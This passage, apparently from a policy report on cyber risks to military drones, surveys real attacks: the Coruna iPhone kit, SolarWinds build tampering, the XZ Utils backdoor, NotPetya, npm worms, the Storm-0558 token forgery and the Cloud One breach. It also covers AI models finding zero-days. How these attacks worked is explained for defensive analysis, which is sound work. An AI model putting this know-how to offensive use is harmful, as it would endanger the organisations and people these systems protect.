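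*Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who believes that Coruna cost millions of dollars to develop and is very likely a US government tool. It also quotes a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the US defence contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna. If they and Kaspersky are both right, a US contractor helped to build the tools used in Triangulation. That would make the FSB's accusation more plausible, but it would not prove who used the tools, because a contractor can have several government customers.

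Coruna spread beyond its first users. Google found a surveillance company's customer using parts of it in February 2025, a suspected Russian espionage group using it against Ukrainians that summer, and a criminal group in China using it at the end of the year to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit spread. A separate criminal case shows one way such tools can spread. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer over three years and sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency to a Russian broker that supplies the Russian government. The announcement does not connect Williams to Coruna.

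Coruna does not work against the latest version of iOS. One of its browser exploits uses a flaw that Apple fixed in January 2024, more than a year before Google first found the kit in use. The Russian group and the criminals could therefore use an expensive spying tool against anyone who had not updated, without discovering any of the flaws it exploits.

### Servers and firewalls

Breaking into a server that is open to the internet can be much easier than breaking into a phone. In May 2023 Cl0p, an extortion gang, began exploiting an unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a product that organisations use to exchange large or sensitive files. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an outsider enters text that the server treats as a command to its database. The FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the advisory *#StopRansomware* (2023) on 7 June.

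The files the CL0P gang wanted were in databases behind the MOVEit Transfer servers it broke into, so it did not need a long chain of exploits. It installed a small program on each server and copied the data. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI warn organizations that CL0P ransomware group exploits MOVEit Transfer vulnerability*, the attacks began on 27 May, and CISA and the FBI expected widespread exploitation of unpatched systems in private and public networks.

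Vumetric's *Clop Ransomware Gang Likely Aware of MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability Since 2021* (2023) suggests that the gang knew about the flaw for about two years before attacking. If so, it kept the flaw secret and then attacked many organisations at once, before the maker could respond. A military unit might likewise save a flaw in an enemy's drones for the first day of a war.

The 2025 attacks on Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances defeated a security product. These devices are firewalls, which filter the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. In May, several government agencies told Cisco that hackers were using the devices to attack federal networks (SiliconANGLE, 2025). CISA issued an emergency directive on 25 September. Two unnamed officials said the attackers had compromised several federal agencies, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Directive Requires Feds To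 Mitigate Cisco Zero-Days By EOD Today*.

CISA's *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* warns that the attackers altered the memory that holds the device's start-up code, so they kept their access through restarts and software upgrades. An agency that installed the fix could still have an intruder inside its firewall. Cisco believed the attackers had been able to do this since at least 2024, so they may have had access for a year or more before anyone noticed. Cisco's Firepower models have Secure Boot, which checks the start-up code, and CISA says it would have detected the change. Drones would benefit from the same check, because a crew that reinstalls the flight software after a suspected break-in needs to know whether that removed the intruder.

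Cisco linked the attacks to ArcaneDoor, an earlier campaign believed to be the work of a state. CISA referred to an "advanced threat actor" but did not name a country.

In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft identified two of the attackers as Chinese state groups, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon. A third group, Storm-2603, used the same flaws that month to spread ransomware. Microsoft had only "medium confidence" that this group was based in China, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Blames ‘China-Based Threat Actor’ for SharePoint Attacks*.

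The attacks began on 7 July, about two weeks before Microsoft named the groups, and hit more than 400 organisations, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). One was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear weapons stockpile. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Attack US Nuclear Weapons Agency Using SharePoint Loophole, Says Microsoft* relayed a single-source report that the hackers had probably obtained no classified information there. Drawings and maintenance schedules on a weapons agency's document server could help someone plan a later attack, though breaking into such a server is far from gaining control of a weapon.

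CyberScoop reported that the two SharePoint zero-days were variants of flaws already made public. A fix can block one way of exploiting a flaw but leave another open, so the underlying flaw may remain even after an owner installs every update.

### AI and the cost of finding flaws

Finding and combining several unknown flaws takes rare skills and a lot of time, but language models are reducing both requirements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's researchers, quoted in *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (brontosaurusrex, 2026), said that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Many of the flaws were 10 or 20 years old, and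 the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

The OpenBSD flaw is a reason not to trust old code just because it has worked for decades. Weapons often stay in service that long, and an AI model may quickly find a flaw that people have missed the whole time.

Mythos Preview could also combine flaws into a single exploit. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a browser exploit in which the model used four. Layered defences slow attackers partly because each layer takes more expert labour to break, and this protection weakens if a machine can do that work.

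Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $125 per million written. If one search for flaws read 20 million tokens and wrote 2 million, it would cost $750. A thousand such searches would cost $750,000, still less than the millions of dollars that Coruna supposedly cost. This rough comparison favors the model, because Coruna's price presumably included testing and turning the flaws into a dependable product, and many searches would find nothing useful.

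Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic at first gave the model to a limited group of organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of zero-days. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reported that the project, with about 50 partners, found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in its first month. These figures come from a company that sells the model, and a count of flaws does not show how many an attacker could have used or how many the partners have repaired. The OpenBSD flaw is better evidence because it now has a fix.

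Defenders have the source code, which attackers often lack, and can search a program for flaws before releasing it. Anthropic hopes Glasswing will give defenders a lasting lead, but it also expects similar capabilities to spread soon to less responsible users. The outcome depends on whether fixes reach devices before attackers can exploit the same flaws. Finding a flaw takes a model and some money, but somebody has to write the fix, test it and install it on every affected device. Each fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and models could help them turn that clue into an exploit sooner.

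### Days exposed on a phone and on a drone

Slow patching is therefore becoming more dangerous. CISA gave federal agencies one day to patch Cisco firewalls, according to The Record's *Federal agencies given one day to patch exploited Cisco firewall bugs*. The owner of an armed drone could rarely patch it that fast. Engineers must check that the patch does not affect flight or the release of weapons, an official may have to authorise it, and crews may have to load it by hand onto aircraft in distant warehouses.

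Suppose a phone and a drone share software that receives 24 important fixes a year. The phone's owner installs all available fixes every 30 days, and the drone's owner does so every 365 days. If fixes come out at random times, the average wait before a fix is installed is half the interval, which is 15 days for the phone and about 183 for the drone. On an average day, the phone is missing about one fix and the drone is missing about 12.

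Attackers also need time to turn a fix into an exploit. Let T be the number of days between updates and a the number of days attackers need, with a no greater than T. The share of fixes that wait longer than a days is (T − a)/T, and after the exploit is ready, these wait another (T − a)/2 days on average. Multiplying the two gives the average number of days exposed per flaw:

(T − a)² / 2T

| Time attackers need | Phone updated every 30 days | Drone updated every 365 days |
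|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 days | 154 days |
| 10 days | 7 days | 173 days |
| 1 day | 14 days | 182 days |

If attackers need a month to exploit known flaws, monthly updates protect the phone from those flaws completely, while the drone is still exposed for about five months. Faster attackers take away much of the phone's advantage, but it remains far less exposed than the drone.

The calculation leaves out the period before a fix exists, when both devices are equally vulnerable. If attackers secretly use a flaw for 210 days, roughly as long as FORCEDENTRY, the phone is vulnerable for about 225 days in total and the drone for about 393. The drone's total is less than twice the phone's, instead of twelve times. Frequent updates protect well against groups that reuse old exploits, as the later users of Coruna did, but poorly against whoever discovers a flaw first.

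Being exposed on a given day also doesn't make an attack likely that day. Anyone who knows a phone's number can send it a message, but an attacker has to get within radio range of the drone or reach it through its maintenance equipment or suppliers. The drone's software may also be harder to obtain and study, unless the maker used widely used commercial components. The drone's owner could reduce the remaining exposure by updating every month, but would then have to accept new code from suppliers more often, with much less time to examine each delivery.

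## Trust in suppliers and updates

There is also a risk in accepting new code from suppliers more often, and attackers have exploited it several times since 2017. They hid their code in updates from established companies and in free software that thousands of other programs use, and the victims installed it themselves. In these supply-chain attacks, the attacker reaches a target through a supplier, component, tool or update that the target trusts.

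### The path of one update

Suppose the armed drone's radio software accepts messages that are too long, and the manufacturer has to fix it. A programmer changes a few lines of source code, and a colleague reads and approves the change. The colleague does not read the free compression library that the radio software also uses. Volunteers maintain that library, and the company takes their latest release as is.

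A computer called the build server then collects the company's code and all the libraries, translates them into processor instructions and packs the result into one file. Automated tests confirm that the drone still flies and its radio still connects, but they would not reveal an extra function that stays idle until a certain date. Hardly anyone checks whether the finished file matches the source code.

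Next, the company uses code signing to add a cryptographic mark showing that the file came from the holder of a given key and has not changed since. The signing program first runs the update file, u, through a function, H, that turns any file into a short number called a digest, d = H(u). Changing one character of u gives a completely different d. The program then combines d with the company's private key, k, to produce the signature, s = Sign(k, d). Every drone holds the matching public key, K, which can check signatures but not make them.

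A distribution server sends the update and its signature to a maintenance laptop, and a crew loads both onto the drone. The drone computes a digest of the file it received and installs the update only if the signature is valid for that digest under the signer's public key. If someone has swapped the file on the server or the laptop, the check fails.

A signature check proves that someone with access to the signing key signed this exact file, but not what the file does or what happened to it before signing. If an intruder adds hidden code on the build server, the company signs that code as part of the update, and the check succeeds as it would for a clean one.

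| Step | What somebody checks | What the drone's owner takes on trust | Attacks at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | A colleague reads the company's own changes | The people behind every outside library | XZ Utils, npm packages |
| Build server | Tests confirm that the product works | The finished file contains only what the source code contains | SolarWinds |
| Signing | Only certain staff or machines can use the key | The file was clean when they signed it | No theft of the key needed in SolarWinds or XZ Utils |
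| Distribution | A signature check exposes a swapped file | The server is running and offers the newest version | NotPetya, Russian drone firmware |
| Installation | The drone checks the signature | The drone's stored key and start-up code are genuine | The altered Cisco firewalls |

The armed forces could in principle examine the finished file before installing it, but Ghormley, Amon and colleagues (2025) argue in *The National Need for Software Understanding* that the tools to do this routinely do not exist, and that confidence in national security software rests largely on "unsubstantiated assumption". They work at Sandia National Laboratories and recommend more spending on research of this kind, so they have an interest in describing the problem as serious. But SolarWinds, one of their case studies, supports their argument. Thousands of organisations, some with excellent security staff,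 could have received the altered update, and none publicly reported finding the hidden code before installing the update.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion program is used to monitor and manage network equipment. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an intruder broke into the company's network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified the intruder as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The intruder first added test code to Orion, then in February 2020 began adding a back door, a hidden way into any computer that ran the program.

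CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the attackers altered SolarWinds' Orion software. A program on the build server waited until the server began to assemble Orion, then replaced one source file with an altered copy. It first checked that the original file was the expected version, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led the developers to investigate. Afterwards it put the original back, so a programmer who reread the source code would have found nothing wrong. *Broken Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) explains that SolarWinds then unknowingly signed the altered version and sent it to customers.

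A second build server might have exposed the change. If two machines build the same source code in a fully repeatable way, their files have the same digest, so tampering on only one machine causes a mismatch. Getting identical files takes some work because build tools often insert details such as the time. The comparison is also useless if an intruder controls both machines.

Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June 2020. The back door stayed dormant for about two weeks, then sent information to the Russians, who decided which victims to pursue. According to GAO, SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code and that the Russians went further into fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. Herr and colleagues cite a CISA estimate that up to 30 per cent of the compromises in the wider spying campaign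 did not involve SolarWinds software.

The spies stayed hidden partly because they left most customers alone and partly because of the two-week delay. A similar delay would defeat a drone crew that tested each update on one aircraft for a few days before loading it onto the others. GAO points out that the Russians could have done far more destructive things with their access.

FireEye, a security firm that was also a victim, uncovered the campaign in November 2020, about eight months after the first altered update. In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee, the firm described an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone goes on sale, but FireEye's staff investigated anyway. The alert was triggered by what the intruders did after breaking in, and no check on the update had caught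 them. A drone running altered code might do nothing to trigger such an alert until it failed.

Attackers had tampered with software updates before SolarWinds. Herr and colleagues collected 138 supply-chain attacks and disclosed weaknesses from about a decade. In 36 cases besides SolarWinds, intruders had tampered with updates. In roughly 15 of the 36, they had access to the systems that built or delivered the updates, and researchers or governments have linked nearly half of this smaller group to states. The collection contains only cases that somebody discovered and made public, so it can't show how often such attacks succeed.

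### XZ Utils

The Russians had to break into SolarWinds, but the XZ Utils attacker was given the right to publish updates. XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. In 2021 its lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer who decided which changes went in.

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* traces the attack to late 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful corrections. In 2022, people unknown to the project complained that Collin was working too slowly and pressed him to share control. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 contributions by Jia Tan across several projects. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and first released a version in March 2023. That July, Jia Tan changed the settings of an outside service that tested XZ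 Utils automatically, so that it would test less of the program.

Jia Tan hid the back door in files that looked like test data and altered the build instructions to extract it. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the two releases containing it to 24 February and 9 March 2024. The code targeted the program administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely, and would have let the attacker run commands without logging in.

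Liguori (2024) noted on a security mailing list the day the news broke that the attacker clearly had the XZ Utils project's signing key. The signature therefore correctly identified the attacker, who was a maintainer of the project.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The patience of the operation suggests a state, but that is a guess. The number of machines that received the back door is also unknown. According to Linux Compatible, most of the affected Linux versions were either very new or continuously updated, so few ordinary servers would have had the back door. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says nearly 30,000 packages in two popular versions of Linux used XZ Utils, which shows how widely the program was used but not how many machines were infected. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) says no one had seen the attacker send any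 code through the back door, so its purpose is also unknown.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door in xz by chance. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that logins on his test machines had been using a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors had produced odd warnings. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first altered release. A back door that used less processor time might have gone unnoticed long enough to reach the stable versions of Linux that run most servers.

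Comparing two build servers would not have caught this attack, because both would have built the same malicious release. Freund found that part of the back door was only in the release archive, so comparing the archive with the project's public source code would have shown a difference. But release archives often contain extra files generated by a build tool, and a reviewer might have dismissed the difference as normal.

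*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) proposes that two out of three independent people should have to sign each release. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any one key, and the three thefts are independent. If p is that chance, the probability of stealing at least two keys is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

or about 0.7 per cent, roughly a seventh of the risk with a single key. The paper is careful to call its application to XZ Utils an analysis on paper, not a reconstruction of the attack.

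The sum is also too optimistic for this case, because Jia Tan was a maintainer and did not need to steal a key. Extra signatures would have helped only if the other signers had read the release closely enough to notice a program hidden in test data. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends review by several people and a public log of signatures, but the log would have listed Jia Tan's signatures as valid. Reviewers cost money, and XZ Utils had trouble keeping even one maintainer. A weapons maker that depends on such a library could pay for a second reviewer, which would be a better use of its money than adding another signature.

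### NotPetya and the npm worm

The attackers behind NotPetya wanted to cause damage, unlike spies and other patient intruders, who want a malicious update to go unnoticed. They broke into the company that makes M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The security firm ESET found a back door in three M.E.Doc updates from April to June 2017 and concluded that whoever wrote it had probably seen the program's source code. On 27 June the attackers used the back door to release NotPetya, which made computers unusable and displayed a ransom demand, although paying could not restore the files. In 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, with the attack.

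According to press reports at the time, M.E.Doc was installed on about a million computers, but there is no firm public count of how many received the altered updates. Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, the NotPetya attackers did not select particular victims from among the recipients. NotPetya copied itself across company networks, and it spread abroad where Ukrainian offices shared a network with foreign headquarters. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the US drug maker Merck, and even hit companies in Russia. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Victims noticed NotPetya at once because their computers stopped working, but the back door had gone unnoticed for about ten weeks before that.

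An attacker who sabotages a drone through its maintenance software could lose control of where the malicious code spreads. If two allies service their aircraft with the same laptops or through the same supplier network, code meant for one country's fleet could ground the other's too.

In September 2025 attackers who appeared to be criminals released a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud on npm. npm is a public registry from which programmers download packages, reusable pieces of code written mostly in JavaScript. The worm automated the whole process, so the attackers didn't have to break into each supplier separately. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key to npm, it added itself to the programmer's own packages and published them as routine updates, which infected other programmers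 who installed them.

CISA counted more than 500 infected packages that month, and a second wave followed in November. Wired-Gov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) gives a figure of up to 25,000 compromised projects, which probably overstates the number of infected products. In November security firms reported a similar number of online code folders, many of which the worm had created to publish the keys it stole. There is no complete count of how many stolen keys were later misused, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Developers and security firms noticed the first wave within about a day, partly because the worm posted what it stole publicly.

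Attacks on npm continued in 2026. In March, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a very popular package for fetching data from web servers, and published two versions that installed a remote-control program. npm removed them within hours. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. The versions did not spread by themselves, but they could reach many computers because so many programs download axios automatically. Programmers get AI packages and ready-made models from similar registries, which carry much the same risks.

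A company that waited a week before using any new package would have avoided most of the npm attacks. The same delay would not have stopped the XZ Utils back door, which went unnoticed for five weeks, or the SolarWinds one, which lasted eight months. It would also delay every real fix by a week. A sensible compromise is to install urgent security fixes quickly, after someone has read them, and to wait until other programmers have tried everything else.

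### Firmware for Russian military drones

Attackers have also reached the update system of drones used in war. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front makes "1001", modified firmware (the software built into a device) for consumer drones from the Chinese company DJI. It removes limits on height and distance and makes the drones harder to detect and mislead. Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the group does not publish the firmware, apparently to keep it away from Ukraine and civilians. Service centres install it from special laptops, known as terminals, which receive new versions from the group's servers.

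In July 2025 the group announced that hackers had broken into those servers, displayed false messages on the terminals and shut the servers down. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the group told operators to disconnect their terminals as a precaution. Nobody had claimed responsibility when the two accounts appeared, but Shakirov thought it was reasonable to guess that Ukrainian intelligence was behind the attack.

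Both accounts rely on the group's own posts, so the victim is the only source. It had little reason to invent an embarrassing break-in, and it needed to warn hundreds of service centres, so the attack probably happened. Its assurance that the firmware was unaltered is less convincing. The group wanted its users to keep trusting the product, and according to Shakirov, the group's check covered only firmware installed in the week before the attack. Intruders who had been on the servers for longer could have altered earlier versions. There is no public evidence that they did, but there has been no independent examination either.

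The effect on the front is just as uncertain. The group claimed 200,000 modified drones by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May, and Shakirov calculates from this a rate of 500 to 560 a day. At that rate, a ten-day shutdown would have delayed more than 5,000 drones. But nobody outside the group can check its numbers, and the analyst Samuel Bendett doubted its earlier claim of 90,000 (DroneXL, 2024). Russian units could also use other modified firmware, and drones that already had "1001" did not need the servers to fly.

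Attackers have made similar claims. In February 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had disrupted servers for other Russian drone-modification software. The Kyiv Post reported that Russian forces had lost access to their drones as a result. Shakirov, describing what appears to be the same attack, says only that it stopped users from updating their drone controllers. Later in July 2025, hackers claimed to have attacked Gaskar Group, a Russian drone company, but The Record could not verify this, and the company acknowledged only an attempted attack.

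The known facts of the "1001" attack are consistent with a loss of availability. The hackers stopped the updates, and there is no evidence that they took control of any drone. But they could send a false message to terminals across the network, which is a worrying amount of access. They might also have been able to send false firmware, depending on where the group that issued the updates kept its signing key, if it had one. The hackers would have had everything they needed if the key was on the server they breached, but could only have stopped deliveries if it was on a separate machine.

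### The pagers in Lebanon

The best-known recent attack through a supplier used hardware. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded at almost the same moment, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. Lebanese officials reported at least 37 deaths, including children, and about 3,000 people wounded. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the operation.

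Hezbollah's pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Israeli agents had arranged for explosives to be put in the batteries. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport scanners after delivery and found nothing suspicious. Like SolarWinds' customers, Hezbollah bought what looked like a normal product from a normal supplier, and its inspection missed the tampering.

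Hardware attacks are much harder to extend to more devices, however. The Israelis had to manufacture every dangerous pager and get it to the intended users, and they could not use pagers from other suppliers. A software attacker can copy the same code at almost no cost and reach weapons that the buyer inspected and accepted years ago. Defenders also have different options in each case. A buyer can take apart a few pagers from each delivery and compare them with a trusted design. An army that discovers bad software can often replace it with an update, but it can't remove an explosive that way.

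### Malicious code, accidental flaws and foreign control

Officials use the phrase "supply-chain risk" for problems that call for different responses. When an attacker plants malicious code, such as the XZ Utils back door, the system's owner has to remove it, work out what the attacker did with it, and look for anything else from the same source.

If a flaw is accidental, fixing it is usually enough. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a file-transfer service in several DJI drones with a built-in login that is the same across the affected models. Someone with access to the drone's internal network or USB connection could fill its storage, which might prevent later firmware updates. The entry contains no allegation that anyone planted the flaw. Programmers often leave such logins in products for convenience,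 but a spy might also plant one, and it is rarely possible to tell which happened from the code alone.

Foreign control of software can be a problem even when the code is sound, because someone abroad can later change it or stop maintaining it. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* gives the example of easyjson, a widely used library maintained by engineers at VK, a Russian company whose chief executive is under US sanctions. Reviewers found no malicious code in easyjson. The sensible response is to keep a copy of the library, be ready to maintain it without VK, and read each new version before using it. Removing it as if it were malware would be an overreaction. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk is a different kind of case, since that dispute was about an American company's limits on how customers could use its model.

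*Hiding in Plain Sight* argues that defence officials should find out who owns and maintains the software in their most important systems. Its example is a surveillance or targeting drone that relies on OpenCV, a free image-analysis library that depends on code from many countries. Many buyers now ask for lists of software components, but these usually give names and versions, not who controls each project. A government can pressure people within its reach, even if they are honest and their past work is excellent. A review could identify this risk before a war, when there is still time to find a replacement.

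The main objection is that nationality is a poor guide to malice. SolarWinds is American, and the maker of M.E.Doc is Ukrainian. The hijacked npm accounts belonged to genuine programmers in many countries. Jia Tan's nationality, like the name, was probably invented. According to sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit*, the people who pressed Collin to hand over control posed as a Singaporean, an Indian and a German. A rule against Russian maintainers would have missed all of these attacks, and would lead future attackers to claim another nationality.

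A maintainer from a friendly country can also cause harm. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, an npm package (also a case study in Ghormley et al.), added code that destroyed files on computers in Russia and Belarus to protest the invasion of Ukraine. For a Russian company that used the package, the foreign maintainer was the danger. An American review that screened maintainers by nationality would have found no cause for concern, although this maintainer had shown that he could put destructive code into other people's products at will.

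These examples do not settle the matter, because they are all attacks that somebody discovered. If a government secretly ordered a domestic company to alter an update for one foreign customer, the public might never find out. Ownership therefore deserves review in critical weapons, but as evidence of who could be forced to change the software or cut off the supply, not of who is likely to be dishonest. Much of the review that *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes does not concern nationality, such as asking who can approve changes and who controls the project's repository. Those questions would have drawn attention to XZ Utils, where an exhausted volunteer had just given a stranger the power to publish releases.

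*Wolves in the Repository* concludes that it is hard to tell an attacker like Jia Tan from an enthusiastic newcomer, and free software could not survive without such newcomers. A drone maker can avoid having to judge anyone's character by ensuring that no single person, at home or abroad, can both change the weapon's software and release it.

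## Who can give commands: credentials, administrators and human approval

A rule that no single person may both change the weapon's software and release it works only if the computers can distinguish one person from another. They do this with credentials, which are proofs of identity such as passwords, login codes and cryptographic keys. An attacker who steals an administrator's credentials can act as that administrator, and the software will carry out the attacker's commands. Proving the software correct does not prevent this, because the software is working as its programmers intended.

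### Identity, permission and knowledge

Authentication establishes who the user is. When the operator of the armed drone starts her shift, she types a password and a code from her phone, and the control station accepts her identity. Authorisation determines what she may do. She might be allowed to order attacks in one sector but not to load new software. Informed approval means that she knows what she is approving. If her screen shows a tank but her order sends the weapon to an ambulance, she has not approved that attack, even though the station identified her correctly and she has the right to give orders.

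Software can check a person's identity and permissions but not what she believes, so engineers can only try to make sure that the order sent from her station matches what her screen shows.

To avoid asking users for a password with every request, a server checks it once and then issues a token, a small piece of data sent with each later request. The token contains the user's name, her permissions and an expiry time. The server signs the token with a private key, much as a manufacturer signs an update, and other services let her in if the signature is valid.

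An attacker who copies a token from a user's laptop can act as that user until the token expires. The attacker doesn't need the code from the user's phone, because the user has already entered it. Stealing the server's private key is far more useful, because the attacker can then write any name into a token, sign it, and act as any user.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of Microsoft's own keys to break into its customers' email. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents, links the group to the Chinese government. The group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded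 about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer email accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Its staff replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after a large cloud outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The key was meant to work only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, but it had not properly updated the software that distinguished between them. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Storm-0558 exploited this flaw to reach government mail, though it would not have needed it to read personal accounts. The key and the flaw together gave the group access to essentially any Exchange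 Online account in the world.

The State Department noticed the intrusion in June, at least a month after it began. Its security staff had written a rule, known as Big Yellow Taxi, that compared the programs opening each mailbox with the ones that usually did. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the new alerts could have been harmless, but the staff investigated. Checking behaviour after login was important because the forged tokens had passed every check at login.

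The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which the Commerce Department did not have. Microsoft switched the log on for Commerce after the break-in, but it recorded only new activity, not what the intruders had already done. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs to all customers at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. A drone unit would likewise need, from the first day of service, a record of every order and the account used to give it.

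How Storm-0558 obtained the key is still unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 explanations, including a disloyal employee and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said publicly that the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Board objected to the delay because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause could not judge their own risk. It also called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

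Microsoft suspects a link to an earlier break-in but has no direct evidence of the link. It believes Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login. The group copied a token from the device and used it to enter Microsoft's network as that engineer.

The Board recommends several protections, each already used by at least one large cloud company. They work against different kinds of theft, and the table shows this for four of the protections.

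| Protection | Against a thief with the signing key | Against a thief with one user's token |
|---|---|---|
| Replace keys automatically, for instance every month | The stolen key soon stops working | Little effect, because most tokens expire sooner |
| Record every token at issue and reject all others | Forged tokens fail | The owner can cancel the token, but only after noticing the theft |
| Use a separate key for each customer | The thief reaches one customer | No effect |
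| Tie each token to one session or request | Little effect alone, because the thief can forge a token for a new session | The copied token fails elsewhere |

The second protection would have been the most direct defence against Storm-0558, but it is hard to use on a drone because an aircraft under jamming cannot query a database on the ground to check whether a token is genuine. It would have to rely on keys that the crew loads before each flight and that expire soon after landing.

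### The breach of Cloud One

Administrators configure and manage a cloud or network through a layer called the control plane. From there they can start and delete servers, copy stored data and decide who else gets access. On the armed drone's cloud service, they would have this control over the training data, the model weights and the server that sends out updates.

The US Air Force began Cloud One, a large platform of this kind, in 2017. It runs on services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. Its managers said in *Cloud One*, a 2023 FedScoop commentary, that it hosted about 100 applications, including one that tracked the training and health of military dogs. Federal News Network's *DoD Cloud Exchange Keynote* (2021) reported that teams writing software for the F-16, the F-35 and ground-based nuclear weapons had moved their work to Platform One, a set of development tools that ran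 on Cloud One.

Nicolas Chaillan, then the Air Force's chief software officer, praised the platform's single sign-on, which lets users reach many systems with one login. Users have fewer passwords to lose, and an administrator can lock out a departing employee in one step. But a thief who steals a user's login can also reach many systems with it.

On 27 November 2026 Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force’s flagship Cloud One platform* disclosed a break-in, citing three people familiar with it. Two of them said staff had discovered it within about the previous month while upgrading the system. One said the hackers had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, which the person compared to a universal remote. In theory, intruders could have used the control plane to check which aircraft were ready to fly or where spare parts were going. Reuters could not establish whether they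 had done so, who they were, or whether they had taken any data.

The Associated Press (2026) gave a much milder account from one anonymous source, who said the hackers got in early in 2026 and called the breach a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems. The source also said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat, although two White House councils were still involved in an investigation.

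Both reports could be right about the dates, because Reuters' sources said when the break-in was discovered and the Associated Press' source said when it happened. In that case, the intruders may have had access for much of the year before anyone noticed.

The disagreement about severity is harder to settle. Reuters had more sources, who said that the Air Force paused the transfer of office applications to Cloud One, some users lost their administrator rights, and staff could not update the applications already there. These restrictions suggest that officials took the breach seriously, but a cautious administrator might impose them before knowing whether the intruders had done any harm. IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked* quotes a Pentagon official who called the department's systems "safe, secure" without confirming or denying the breach.

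Cloud One also hosts a system that combines air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Nobody has shown that the hackers entered either system, as IBTimes UK points out, or that they accessed Platform One. Control of a cloud does not automatically give access to everything on it. If an application encrypts its data with a key stored elsewhere, for example, an administrator can delete the data but not read it.

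Blocking the updates also left staff unable to fix known flaws just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious ones. An attacker might be able to ground a fleet just by being discovered in its update system, because the owner would have to stop trusting that system until someone had examined it.

In their 2023 commentary, Cloud One's managers claimed a "100% success rate" against about 10 million attempted intrusions a year. They could count only the attempts they noticed, so the figure does not rule out undetected intrusions.

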